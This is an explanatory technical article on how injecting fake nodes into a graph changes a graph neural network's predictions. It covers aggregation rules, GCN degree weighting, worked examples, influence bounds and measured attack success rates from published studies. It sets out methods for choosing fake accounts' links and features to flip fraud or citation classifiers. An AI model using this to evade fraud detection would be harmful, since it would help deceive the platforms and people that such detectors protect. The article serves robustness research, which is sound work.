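# How Adding a Node to a Graph Changes a Message-Passing Model's Predictions, and Why the Effect Is Hard to Foresee

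## What a message-passing model computes, and what an attacker can change

A graph neural network is a neural network whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes and the links between them. In a social network, for example, each account is a node and each friendship is a link. Each account also has a list of numbers, called its features, which might record the account's age, how often it posts and which words appear in its profile. Moderators have checked a few hundred accounts and labelled them genuine or fraudulent, and the operator wants to predict the labels of all the others. This task is called node classification. *RIPPLE++* (Naman, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists fraud detection, traffic forecasting and shopping recommendations among the current uses of graph neural networks.

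The links help because linked accounts tend to be alike, which network scientists call homophily. An account with a bland profile is easier to judge if most of its friends are known fraudsters. But because the model relies on an account's friends, anyone who registers a new account and links it to existing ones can change how the model classifies accounts they have never had access to.

### From features to a prediction

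Most graph neural networks are message-passing models, which work in layers. Each node starts with its own features. In every layer, the model merges the current numbers of a node's neighbours into a single message, then uses that message to revise the node's own numbers:

m(v) = AGGREGATE( h(u) for every neighbour u of v )

h′(v) = UPDATE( h(v), m(v) )

Here h(v) is the list of numbers attached to node v before the layer, m(v) is the merged message, and h′(v) is the list after the layer. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) introduced the framework as a common description of at least eight earlier models. AGGREGATE accepts any number of neighbours, and their order doesn't affect the result. UPDATE contains learned weights that all nodes share. The model can therefore apply the same rule to a node added after training as to every other node.

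The standard model is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Its rule updates all the nodes at once:

H′ = σ( D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) H W )

H is a table with one row of numbers per node. Before the first layer, it is the feature table, X. A, the adjacency matrix, has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Adding it to A links every node to itself, so the layer also uses the node's own numbers. D is a diagonal matrix of degrees, where a node's degree is its number of links, including the one to itself. W holds the layer's trainable weights. The activation σ is a non-linear function, usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest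 unchanged.

The two copies of D^(−1/2) set how much each neighbour counts. The weight between linked nodes u and v is 1/√(d(u)·d(v)), where d is a node's degree, counting its link to itself. An account with three friends therefore has degree 4. Its own numbers get a weight of 1/4, and so do those of a friend who also has degree 4. A friend with 99 friends has degree 100, so its numbers get a weight of 1/√400, or 1/20. A popular account counts for less, and the weight on any link depends on how many other links its two nodes have.

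Kipf and Welling's usual model has two layers:

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W₀ ) · W₁ )

Â stands for D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2). The second layer produces one score per class for each node, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W₀ and W₁ until the predictions fit the labelled nodes. Cora is a network of 2,708 scientific papers with 5,429 citation links and seven topics. Kipf and Welling trained on it using the labels of only 20 papers per topic, but the features and links of all the papers. Research on attacks often uses Cora and two other citation networks, Citeseer and Pubmed.

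GCN aggregates with a weighted sum. Other models take a plain sum, mean or maximum for each feature separately, and attention models compute the weight on each link from the features of the two nodes it joins. Suppose an account has two friends whose values for some feature are 0 and 4. The sum and maximum are both 4, and the mean is 2. If it had four friends with values 0, 0, 4 and 4, the sum would double to 8, but the mean and maximum would not change. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved the general version in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*. After a suitable transformation of the features, a sum can preserve the full collection of neighbours, including repeats, while a mean preserves only the proportions and a maximum only the distinct values.

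The loss can be severe. On graphs drawn from Reddit in which every node had identical features, Xu and colleagues found that models with mean aggregation classified whole graphs no better than chance, at 50% with two classes and 20% with five. Their best sum-based model reached 92.4% and 57.5%. They also point out that the mean does well at node classification when features are rich and rarely repeat, as with the words of an article. (Their paper writes GCN as a plain mean, which simplifies the degree-weighted rule above.)

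The first layer uses information from a node's direct neighbours. By the second layer, those neighbours' numbers already reflect their own neighbours, so the result depends on nodes up to two hops away, where a hop is one step along a link. With k layers, a prediction depends only on what lies within k hops of the node, a region called its receptive field. A change to the graph can therefore affect only predictions for nodes within k hops of it. If every account has ten friends and no friendship circles overlap, the receptive field grows from 101 accounts with two layers to 911 with three.

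An attacker who can add links can enlarge the receptive field. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines the receptive field as everything that could influence the prediction under any change the attacker is allowed to make.

The predicted class is the one with the highest score, and the margin is that score minus the runner-up's. An account with a score of 2.0 for "genuine" and 0.5 for "fraudulent" has a margin of 1.5, which softmax converts to a probability of about 82% for "genuine". If a change to the graph leaves the score for "genuine" below the score for "fraudulent", the margin for the original class becomes negative and the prediction changes to "fraudulent".

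Attackers follow the margin because it moves with every small change, whereas the label stays the same until it flips. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, presented Nettack, one of the first attacks on these models, which searches for the changes that most reduce the margin. They tested it on 40 correctly classified nodes at a time: the ten with the widest margins, the ten with the narrowest and 20 chosen at random. *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification* (2020) uses the same mix and scores an attack by how far the margin falls. Such results depend on which nodes are targeted, because a small drop in margin that flips the label of a node at 0.1 would not flip the label of a node at 1.5.

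### One input for all predictions

In a graph, changing one node can change a model's predictions for other nodes. An image classifier labels each picture separately, so altering the pixels of one photograph may change its label but doesn't affect the labels of other photographs as long as the model's weights stay fixed. Zügner and colleagues drew this contrast in 2018 and distinguished the target, whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from the nodes the attacker controls. Their example is a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change the classification of another account that he cannot access.

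The effect of pooling information from many nodes is hard to foresee. It might make a prediction steadier, because no single node determines it, but it might also let one manipulated node disturb many predictions.

The shared input also constrains the attacker, who can change many predictions at once only by finding a single altered graph that changes them all. A link needed to change one node's prediction may prevent another's from changing. Schuchardt and colleagues treat image segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of one picture, as the same kind of problem, and it is a closer parallel than classifying separate photographs.

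### What the attacker may change

Early attacks mostly edited the existing graph. An edge edit inserts or deletes a link between two existing nodes. Nettack could also change existing nodes' features. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a credit model that rates people as more creditworthy if they are connected to others with good credit. A criminal can easily exploit it by connecting with such people on Facebook or LinkedIn.

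An injection attack leaves the existing nodes and links as they were and adds new nodes. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, which they believed to be the first study of the idea, write the enlarged graph in blocks:

A′ = [ A, Bᵀ ; B, C ]  and  X′ = [ X ; X_fake ]

The semicolons separate rows of blocks. The original tables A and X appear unchanged in the larger ones. B records the links between new and old nodes, C records the links among the new nodes, and X_fake holds the new nodes' features. Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped, and it is included because links run both ways. The attacker chooses B, C and X_fake.

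Without limits on those choices, an attack would be trivial and easy to spot. Wang and colleagues note that a network could readily detect and disable a fake account that linked to everybody. Researchers therefore set a budget. For edits, Zügner and colleagues cap the total number of changed links and features and require the degree distribution to stay close to the original. For injection, *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) limits the number of new nodes and the links each may have, and keeps feature values within the original graph's range. The tightest budget allows one new node with one link, as in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021). *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) compares attacks under the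 same budget and also caps the number of features the new node may switch on.

Attacks also differ in when the attacker alters the graph. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the graph on which an already trained model makes predictions, and the model's weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph before the operator trains the model on it, which changes the weights as well. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning*, studied poisoning attacks in which the attacker injects nodes and chooses false labels for them.

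Researchers have disagreed about whether poisoning or evasion is the realistic setting. Zügner and colleagues favoured poisoning, arguing that node classification models usually train on the whole graph, including unlabelled nodes, so a changed graph requires retraining. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, took evasion as the standard case because operators most often deploy a trained model and apply it to data that arrives later, such as new users. The answer depends on how often an operator retrains. Chen and colleagues adopted the benchmark's setting, and Lan and Yuan also study evasion.

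Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can calculate exactly how its outputs respond to a small change. A black-box attacker cannot see the model's weights or other internals. Dai and colleagues divide black-box attackers into those who receive the model's confidence in each prediction, those who receive only the predicted label, and those who can query the model about some nodes but must attack others.

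A "black-box" attacker can still know a great deal. In the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, the attacker has the entire graph, including all features and the training labels, and can query the model a limited number of times. That is enough to train a surrogate, a substitute model used to plan an attack that the attacker hopes will also work on the real one. Someone who opens an account on a real social network doesn't know who everyone's friends are. Assuming this much knowledge is reasonable for testing defences, which should hold against a well-informed attacker, but it makes the results a poor guide to what an ordinary fraudster could do.

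### Why researchers turned to injected nodes

The main reason to study injection is that it is easier for an attacker than changing existing links or features. Wang and colleagues argue that those changes require logging in to other people's accounts, which is almost impossible, while registering fake accounts is easy. Sun and colleagues list three ways to alter other people's links: break into their accounts, break into the database, or manipulate them into making the changes themselves. All three are difficult to carry out without being caught.

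In 2020 the KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, asked entrants to inject nodes into a large academic graph. Zheng and colleagues based their benchmark's limits on that contest but corrected a flaw. The contest had let defenders see the test nodes during training, so a defender could memorise the original nodes and treat any unfamiliar one as fake.

Chen and colleagues proved that, against a simplified GCN without activation functions or defences, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best editing attack, using no more budget. For any link that an editing attacker would insert between two nodes, an injecting attacker can place a new node between them and choose its features to produce the same effect on the target, then adjust those features to do more harm. However, one unit of budget lets the injector add a whole node with several links and features, whereas the editor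 can change only a single link or feature.

The weak point in the argument about cost is that a fake profile affects the prediction for a real member only once a link joins them, and on a friendship network the member has to accept that link. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker would have to manipulate real members into linking to the fake profiles. The formal problem omits this difficulty, because the attacker can write the links directly into B, up to the budget.

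Citation networks fit the formal problem better. A new paper can cite any older one without permission, and because Kipf and Welling treat citations as two-way links, the prediction for the older paper then depends on the new one. Wang and colleagues used social networks to motivate the attack but tested it on Cora and Citeseer, which are citation networks. In 2026, Lan and Yuan still motivate the attack with new accounts that connect to existing users, but all four of their test graphs are citation networks.

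## What one added node does, layer by layer

When a new paper cites an older one, it can change the model's prediction for the older paper in three ways. The new paper's features travel along the link as a message. The link also raises the older paper's degree, which changes the weights on the messages it was already receiving. And if the new paper cites several older papers, it creates two-step paths between them, so papers that were far apart can now influence one another.

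The new message and the changed weights both appear within a single layer. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, write the first-layer change in a node's merged message as two sums:

Δm(v) = Σ Δw(u)·h(u) over old neighbours + Σ w(u)·h(u) over new neighbours

w(u) is the weight on neighbour u's message, and Δ marks a change. The new paths have no term here because they take two layers to form. The new node receives its neighbours' numbers in one layer and passes them on in the next.

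Zou and colleagues also proved that for any model whose predictions depend on the links and don't change when the nodes are renumbered, there is some graph in which adding nodes changes a prediction. The proof doesn't establish the size or direction of the change on a given graph. Both depend heavily on how the model weights its messages.

Suppose a fake account befriends an account with three friends, whose degree is 4 counting its link to itself. With sum aggregation, the new message gets a weight of 1 and the existing weights don't change. With a mean, the new message gets a weight of 1/5, and the four existing weights fall from 1/4 to 1/5. With GCN weights, the new message gets a weight of 1/√(2·5), or about 0.32, if the fake account has no other links, but only about 0.04 if it has 100 others. The weight on the account's own message falls from 0.25 to 0.20, and the weight on a message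 from a friend of degree 4 falls from 0.25 to about 0.22.

These effects matter less for an account with many friends. If the account had 99 friends and the model averaged their messages, the extra link would lower the weight of each existing friend by only about 1%.

Max aggregation doesn't weight messages, so a new message changes the result only where it exceeds the current maximum. Naman and colleagues use this to save computation when updating predictions as a graph changes. Their system stops propagating a change at any node whose maximum stays the same.

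### How a node with no features changes predictions

A new node whose features are all zero sends an empty message in the first layer, but it can still change other nodes' predictions. Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, derive the effect for a two-layer linear model, which is a GCN without the activation function:

Z = S² X Θ

S holds the weights between nodes, X holds the nodes' features, and Θ combines the learned weights of both layers. The entry of S² for nodes u and w is the sum, over all two-step paths between them, of the product of the two weights along each path. This entry measures how much w's features count towards u's output.

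An injected node adds one row and one column to S. Let S_v be the column of weights on its links to the old nodes:

S_p = [ S, S_v ; S_vᵀ, 0 ]

The zero means that the new node has no link to itself. Multiplying this table by itself gives:

S_p² = [ S² + S_v S_vᵀ, S S_v ; S_vᵀ S, S_vᵀ S_v ]

Only the top row matters for the old nodes. If x is the new node's row of features, their outputs become:

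Z_p = Z + S_v S_vᵀ X Θ + S S_v x Θ

The last term carries the new node's own features, so it disappears when they are zero. The middle term doesn't contain x at all. For two old nodes u and w, the entry of S_v S_vᵀ is the weight on the new node's link to u times the weight on its link to w. It is above zero whenever the new node links to both. A blank profile with ten friends therefore connects 45 pairs of accounts by new two-step paths. It also gives each of the ten friends a path back to itself, from the friend to the new node and back again. (Kohli and Sikdar use the same identity to choose an attacker's links, with an eigenvector calculation.)

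This derivation holds the old weights in S fixed. That is correct for a plain sum, where every link has a weight of 1 whatever else happens. With a mean or GCN weights, the new links also change S. With a mean, the weights that the new node puts on its neighbours also differ from the weights S_v that they put on it, because each node divides by its own count. Let R_v be the row of weights that the new node puts on the old nodes (with GCN weights it is just S_vᵀ), c the weight it puts on its own numbers, and S′ the old block after the change. The same multiplication then gives the full difference:

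Z_p − Z = (S′² − S²) X Θ + S_v R_v X Θ + (S′ S_v + c S_v) x Θ

The terms are, in order, the effects of changed weights, new paths and the new node's own message. They can have opposite signs, and they add up exactly only in a linear model, because an activation such as ReLU sets negative values to zero, whatever their size.

Changed weights can offset most of the new paths' effect. Kohli and Sikdar attacked a linear model that had 87% accuracy on Cora. In one version, the attacker wrote directly into S, which left the old weights unchanged, and two injected nodes with zero features lowered accuracy by 59 percentage points. In the other version, the model received the links and calculated its own weights, and two injected nodes lowered accuracy by 0.07 points.

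The size of that gap is partly an artefact of the attack, which spreads faint links with fractional weights across the whole graph. Publishing a paper or opening an account can't create links like these. Recalculating the weights also does not protect a model against many injected nodes. With 135 of them, the loss reached 42 points.

The same experiments show how much the aggregation rule matters. GraphSAGE, a widely used model that takes a mean, lost about 3 points when 135 nodes with zero features were injected. When Kohli and Sikdar replaced its mean with a sum, it lost 49. They attribute the difference to the mean dividing by the total weight of a node's links, which leaves the low-weight new links with little influence. The injected nodes' features also mattered. The original GraphSAGE lost about 9 points when those features were copied from real papers and 55 when they were random numbers.

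### A four-node example

These effects oppose each other in a graph small enough to work out by hand. Four nodes form a path, t–a–b–c, and each has one feature, with values 1, 1, −1 and −1 respectively. The model has two layers, and in each layer every node takes the mean of its own value and its neighbours' values. There are no learned weights or activation functions. The sign of a node's output determines its predicted class.

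In the first layer, t becomes (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and a becomes (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.333. By symmetry, b becomes −0.333 and c becomes −1. The second layer averages again and outputs 0.667 for t, 0.333 for a, −0.333 for b and −0.667 for c.

Now link a new node v, with feature 0, to a. Only a has a new neighbour, so it is the only old node that changes in the first layer:

a = (1 + 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = 0.250

v = (0 + 1)/2 = 0.500

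In the second layer the change reaches a's neighbours:

t = (1 + 0.250)/2 = 0.625

a = (1 + 0.250 − 0.333 + 0.500)/4 = 0.354

b = (0.250 − 0.333 − 1)/3 = −0.361

c = (−0.333 − 1)/2 = −0.667

Adding v lowers node a's value after the first layer from 0.333 to 0.250 but raises its final output from 0.333 to 0.354, so a calculation that stopped after one layer would get the direction of the change wrong. The final output rises because some of a's own value returns to it through v. In the first layer v takes half of its value from a, and in the second layer a takes a quarter of its value from v. This path adds 1/2 × 1/4 × 1 = 0.125 to a's output, and the changed weights subtract 0.104, for a net rise of 0.021.

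The return path exists only because the link runs both ways. If v sent messages to a but received none, v would still be at 0 after the first layer and a would end at 0.229, well below its starting value. The outputs of t and b would be the same as with a two-way link. Naman and colleagues point out that if v instead receives messages but sends none, no other node's numbers change. An account that follows others without being followed back might therefore affect others a great deal or not at all, depending on which way the operator lets messages run.

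The new node flips no predictions in this example, and it narrows the margin only at t. The outputs of a and b both move further from zero, so their predictions become more confident.

The attacker also chooses v's feature. If its value is x instead of 0, the outputs become:

t = 0.625 + 0.125x

a = 0.354 + 0.188x

b = −0.361 + 0.083x

With x = −1, a's output drops to 0.167, half its original value, but stays positive. It turns negative only if x is below about −1.9, which is outside the range of the original features, so an attacker could not use such a value under the limits Chen and colleagues set. No value of x leaves every output unchanged, because a stays at 0.333 only if x is −1/9, while t and b keep their original outputs only if x is 1/3.

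With a single link, the only new path leads from a back to a. If v, again with feature 0, is linked to t and c instead, it creates a new path between two different nodes. Nodes t and c were three hops apart, so c's feature had no effect on t's output in a two-layer model. Now they are two hops apart, and t's output is 0.333. Changing c's feature from −1 to −4 would lower t's output to 0, even though the features of t and v stay the same.

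Other aggregation rules give different results on the same path. With a sum, the outputs before the injection are 3, 2, −2 and −3. Linking v, with feature 0, to a raises a's output from 2 to 3 and leaves the other outputs unchanged, exactly as S_v S_vᵀ predicts when the old weights stay fixed. With a maximum, adding the same node changes none of the four outputs.

### Why GCN weights reach one hop further

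Under the mean, c kept its output of −0.667. It is three hops from v, and a two-layer model carries v's influence only two hops. Repeating the calculation with GCN weights gives a different answer for c:

| Node | Hops from v | Mean, before | Mean, after | GCN, before | GCN, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.333 | 0.354 | 0.371 | 0.375 |
| t | 2 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.621 | 0.538 |
| b | 2 | −0.333 | −0.361 | −0.371 | −0.431 |
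| c | 3 | −0.667 | −0.667 | −0.621 | −0.639 |

Counting links to themselves, a and b both start with degree 3, so the weight between them is 1/√(3·3) = 0.333. The new link raises a's degree to 4, which lowers that weight to 1/√(4·3) = 0.289. Both a and b use this weight. In the first layer, b therefore receives less of a's positive value:

b before = 0.333 − 0.333 − 0.408 = −0.408

b after = 0.289 − 0.333 − 0.408 = −0.453

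So b, two hops from v, has already changed after one layer. In the second layer c gives b's value a weight of 0.408 and its own first-layer value, −0.908, a weight of 0.5:

c before = 0.408 × (−0.408) + 0.5 × (−0.908) = −0.621

c after = 0.408 × (−0.453) + 0.5 × (−0.908) = −0.639

With mean aggregation, each node divides by its own number of neighbours. When a gains a neighbour, a's average changes, but b still takes one third of its value from a.

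Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental GNN Embedding Computation on Streaming Graphs*, found the same difference while building a system that updates predictions as links arrive. In their breakdown of ten models, a GCN message includes the sender's degree, while GraphSAGE divides only by the number of messages the receiver gets. When a node's degree changes, the GCN messages on all of its links therefore change too. They report that earlier systems could not handle this and recalculated a GCN node's value from all its neighbours instead of updating only the part that had changed.

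Repeating this argument for L layers shows that an injected node can change outputs up to L hops away if the model uses a mean, a plain sum or standard attention, and up to L + 1 hops away if it uses GCN weights. Standard attention stops at L hops because it compares each message only with the others that the same node receives.

Naman and colleagues say that any change to the graph affects nodes at most L hops away. Their example adds a link in a two-layer model with sum aggregation, where this limit is correct. The limit also holds with GCN weights if hops are counted from a, whose degree changed, since c is two hops from a. It fails only if hops are counted from the injected node.

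The new node v has only a limited effect at the extra hop. Its feature does not reach c in two layers, so c's output moves from −0.621 to −0.639 whatever value the attacker gives v. The attacker can influence c only by choosing where to attach v. The shift at c is also small, 0.018 compared with 0.083 at t. Still, a search for affected nodes that stopped at L hops would miss c.

### A bound for the first layer

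Calculating every affected output is easy for four nodes but slow for millions, so a formula that estimates the change from a few local quantities would be useful. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) derives one for its injection attack on models that use a language model to turn each node's text into features.

They start with one layer that takes a mean. Suppose a node averages n messages, whose mean is m, and then gains a new neighbour with features x. Its average changes by exactly:

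(x − m)/(n + 1)

The change is large when the new node's features differ greatly from those the receiver already aggregates and the receiver has few neighbours. For node a in the four-node path, n is 3, m is 1/3 and x is 0, so the formula gives −0.083, which matches the fall from 0.333 to 0.250.

To get from this average to a prediction, Ma and colleagues assume that a bounded change in the average can cause only a bounded change in the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its top class. Their proof arrives at:

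change in confidence ≤ K · ( ‖x − m‖ + k )/(n + 1)

Here ‖x − m‖ is the distance between the two lists of features, k is the number of links the injected node has, and K is a constant that depends on the model. The term with k stands for the effect of the higher degree. It isn't needed for a mean, because dividing by n + 1 instead of n already accounts for that effect. Including it makes the bound looser but not wrong. The proof gives no value for K, so the result describes how the change depends on features and degree but doesn't predict its size for a particular model.

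The larger gap concerns the layers after the first. Ma and colleagues state the bound for every node within two hops of the injected one, but their proof adds the new node to the receiver's list of neighbours, so the proof covers only that node's direct neighbours. In the four-node example, t and b never receive a message from v, so a one-layer calculation shows no change in either, but both change in the second layer.

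Even for a direct neighbour, the one-layer shift can be a poor guide to the final output. Suppose v's feature is 1/3, the mean of the three values that a already averages. The formula then gives a shift of zero, and a stays at 0.333 in the first layer. But v's own value rises to 0.667 in that layer because it takes in a's value, which raises a's output to 0.417 in the second layer. That rise is four times the one produced by a feature of 0, which did shift a in the first layer.

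Ma and colleagues only sketch an extension to GCN weights, for which they expect a bound of the same general form with more complicated degree terms. A formula based on the receiver's new neighbour would still not account for the first-layer changes at t, which falls from 0.908 to 0.854, and b, which falls from −0.408 to −0.453. Neither node has gained a neighbour, and both change only because a's degree did.

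## How far a change travels, and whether it still flips predictions

An injected node can affect nodes well beyond its direct neighbours, and we can count the affected nodes in three ways. The largest count is the number of nodes whose outputs could change, which depends only on the links and the number of layers. The second is the number whose outputs do change, even slightly. The smallest is the number whose predicted class flips, which is what an attacker cares about. In the four-node path, the injected node changed three outputs under mean aggregation but flipped no predictions.

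### How strongly one node influences another

Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, introduced a score for the strength of the effect. (Xu also led the comparison of sums, means and maxima described earlier.) The influence score of node y on node x measures how strongly x's final numbers respond to a small change in y's features:

I(x, y) = Σ | ∂h_x^(k) / ∂h_y^(0) |

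Here h_y^(0) is y's list of input features, h_x^(k) is x's list of numbers after the last of k layers, and the sum covers every pairing of an input feature with an output number. Dividing this sum by its total over all nodes y gives each node's share of the influence on x.

Xu and colleagues proved that in a GCN these shares follow a random walk. The walk starts at x, the node the model is classifying, and at each step it moves to a neighbour or stays, with every option equally likely. The chance that the walk is at y after k steps equals y's expected share of the influence on x. Suppose an account and one of its friends both have degree 4, counting self-loops, and the friend knows a stranger whom none of the account's other friends know. In a two-layer model, the stranger's share of influence on the account is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16.

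Without activation functions, this follows because each layer of averaging corresponds to one step of the walk. With ReLU, a message travels along a path through the network only if every value on the way is positive, so Xu and colleagues add the assumption that all paths are open with the same probability. The theorem therefore describes an average over random patterns of open and closed paths. In a trained network, which paths are open depends on the features and the weights, so the theorem may be wrong for a particular pair of nodes. Xu and colleagues also found that heat maps of influence in trained GCNs closely resembled the random walks, which supports the general pattern but doesn't show how large the error is for any one pair.

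The theorem assumes that each node takes a plain mean. With the usual GCN weights, each path from x to y contributes in proportion to:

1/√(d(x)·d(y)) × the product of 1/d(w) over every node w in between

A path's weight is 1 divided by the square root of each end node's degree and by the full degree of every node in between. A high-degree node in the middle therefore weakens a message a lot. Suppose a fake account has one link, so its degree is 2 counting its self-loop, and it sits two hops from a target of degree 4. If the account between them also has degree 4, the path has a weight of 1/√8 × 1/4, or about 0.088. If that account has degree 100 instead, the weight is about 0.0035, which is 25 times smaller.

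The popular intermediary does bring far more accounts within range. Through it, the fake account is within two hops of 98 other accounts, compared with two in the first case. A link to a celebrity thus lets an attacker reach many accounts weakly, and a link to someone obscure reaches a few strongly. (A plain sum has no such trade-off, because every path has a weight of 1.)

Extra layers also spread influence over more nodes, leaving each with a smaller share. How fast this happens depends on the part of the graph. Xu and colleagues show this in a Google Plus social network. A random walk that starts in the dense core soon spreads over almost the entire graph. One that starts on the sparse, tree-like fringe covers very few nodes until it reaches the core, after about five steps, and then suddenly spreads. In a very well-connected core, the number of steps needed to spread almost evenly grows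 only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. After that many layers, every node has nearly the same small share of influence on every other. Residual connections, which add a node's previous numbers back in after each layer, slow the spread because they make the walk stay at the same node more often.

The influence score holds the links fixed and varies the features, so it measures only the effect of the new node's own message once the node is in place. It leaves out the effects of changed weights and new paths. Because it adds up absolute values, a high score could mean either that the attacker can do a lot of harm or that a typical new neighbour makes the prediction more secure. The score is still useful for comparing possible targets, and some attackers rank nodes by random-walk importance before choosing where to link.

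### An upper limit on sensitivity

The random-walk result describes an average, but there is also an upper limit that holds for any features. *gLSTM* (2025) and other recent work rely on a version from 2023, which for a model with L layers is:

‖ ∂h_x^(L) / ∂h_y^(0) ‖ ≤ (c·w·p)^L × (S^L)_xy

The left side again measures how strongly x's output responds to y's features. On the right, c is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for ReLU), w is the largest learned weight, and p is how many numbers each node has. S is still the table of weights between nodes. The entry of S^L for x and y covers paths of L steps, just as the entry of S² covered paths of two steps. *Demystifying Topological Message-Passing with Relational Structures* (2025) extends the result to more general structures than graphs and describes this entry as reflecting the number and strength of the paths.

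If no path of L steps connects y to x, the entry is zero and y's features have no effect on x, which is the hop limit in another form. Within the limit, the bound is usually too loose to rule out a flip. For example, in a two-layer model with 64 numbers per node and a largest weight of 0.5, the first factor is (0.5 × 64)², or 1,024. Multiplying by the 0.0035 for the path through the popular account gives about 3.6. Changing one feature by one unit could therefore move the target's scores by up to 3.6 in total, enough to overturn a margin of 1.5. The actual movement would normally be far smaller, because most weights are below the largest one and their effects partly cancel.

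Most research on this bound treats low sensitivity as a defect, because the model fails to use relevant information from distant nodes. The defect is usually called over-squashing, since each node has to compress more and more incoming information into a list of fixed length. But low sensitivity helps someone protecting predictions against a distant fake account. Rubin, Loomba and Jones (2025), in *Limits of message passing for node classification*, distinguish over-squashing, in which a signal arrives along too few paths to have much effect, from underreaching, in which the model has too few layers for the signal to arrive.

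It is less clear how fast influence fades on real graphs. Saber and Salehi-Abari (2025), in *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies*, estimated this from the links alone. In a model with L layers that takes plain sums and has no activation functions, one node's share of the influence on another equals its share of the L-step walks that end there. They fitted an exponential decay to these shares as layers were added, and called the decay strong if the share halved in fewer than three layers. Datasets for classifying nodes showed less decay than datasets for classifying whole graphs. But their measurements start at a depth equal to the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two nodes. That is much deeper than the two or three layers of the models that researchers usually attack, so the result is little evidence about the influence of a fake account two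 hops away.

A signal can also be lost over a short distance, so the number of hops alone is not enough to tell whether a message will matter. *Short-Range Oversquashing* (2025) studies a task that needs only two layers, where theorems about decay with distance imply no exponential loss. A GCN's performance still fell sharply as the graph grew and more messages had to share the same space.

### How many nodes a change reaches

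The best measurements of how far a change travels come from engineers who want to avoid recalculating every prediction whenever a graph changes. Naman and colleagues applied updates, such as adding a link or changing a node's features, to two large graphs and counted the affected nodes in a three-layer model. The graphs were Arxiv, a network of about 169,000 papers with an average degree of 6.9, and Products, a network of 2.5 million shop products with an average degree of 50.5.

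| Graph | Nodes affected by 1 update | Nodes affected by 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Arxiv | 0.06% (about 100) | 2.2% (about 3,700) |
| Products | 0.7% (about 17,500) | about 37% (about 925,000) |

The average degree in Products is about seven times that in Arxiv, but one update there affects about 170 times as many nodes, because each affected node passes the change to its neighbors at every hop. A hundred updates affect fewer than a hundred times as many nodes as one, since the affected regions overlap.

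The figures depend on the set-up. In a 2025 paper on an earlier version of the system, Naman and colleagues reported larger shares for the same two graphs, rising from 0.1% to about 4% for Arxiv and from 4% to about 80% for Products. That model also had three layers but used GraphSAGE's rule for combining messages. The rule doesn't carry a change any further, so the gap probably comes from which nodes and links the updates involved. An update near a hub can affect far more nodes than one on the fringe. An attacker who can choose where to link could presumably exceed both sets of averages.

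These percentages count the nodes that a system must recalculate. With sums and averages, nearly all of them change, although the change may be tiny. With a minimum or maximum, most do not, because a change stops at any node whose minimum or maximum stays the same. Wu, Li and Mitra (2023), in *InkStream*, applied 100 link updates to Cora and to a graph from the review site Yelp, and found that on average only about 3% of the nodes within reach changed.

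The 3% figure comes from Wu and colleagues' study of ordinary updates, which nobody had chosen to do damage, so it does not measure security. An attacker who can set the new node's features would choose values that exceed the current maximum wherever possible. Limits on feature values restrict this, but still let the attacker match the most extreme value anywhere in the graph.

### How often predictions flip

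Two early attacks measured how often a distant node can flip a prediction. In both, the attacker changes the features of a single existing node, and all links stay as they were. The first is from Takahashi (2020), in *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*. (Despite the title, it is an evasion attack.) Given a target and a wrong class, the attack searches for new features that minimise:

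size of the change + λ × (amount by which the wrong class still trails at the target)

The second term drops to zero once the wrong class scores highest. λ sets the weight on success relative to keeping the change small, and the program repeats the search with different values of λ to find the smallest change that works.

Takahashi also proposed a score for choosing which node to alter. For a candidate two hops from the target, the score is the sum of 1/n(w) over every node w that links to both of them, where n(w) is the number of neighbours w has. A candidate connected through one node with four neighbours scores 0.25, while one connected through two nodes with 20 neighbours each scores 0.10. For longer distances, the score multiplies these fractions along each shortest path and adds up the products. It is close to the random-walk formula and likewise gives less weight to paths through nodes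 with many neighbours, but it counts only the shortest paths.

This simple score predicted the difficulty of an attack well. Takahashi compared candidates two hops from each target, ranking them by score and by how large a change they needed. The rank correlation was 0.92 on Cora-ML, a version of Cora, and 0.96 on Citeseer, where 1 is perfect agreement. The candidate with the highest score needed the smallest change for 85% of targets on Cora-ML and 90% on Citeseer. So an attacker who knows only the links can often tell which of several nodes has the best chance of influencing a target, but can't tell from the score whether the target will flip.

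Takahashi's success rates for randomly chosen nodes, with 200 attacks in each case, were:

| Layers in the GCN | Hops to the target | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 92% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 0% | 8% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 54% | 87% |
| 3 | 4 | 0% | 6% |
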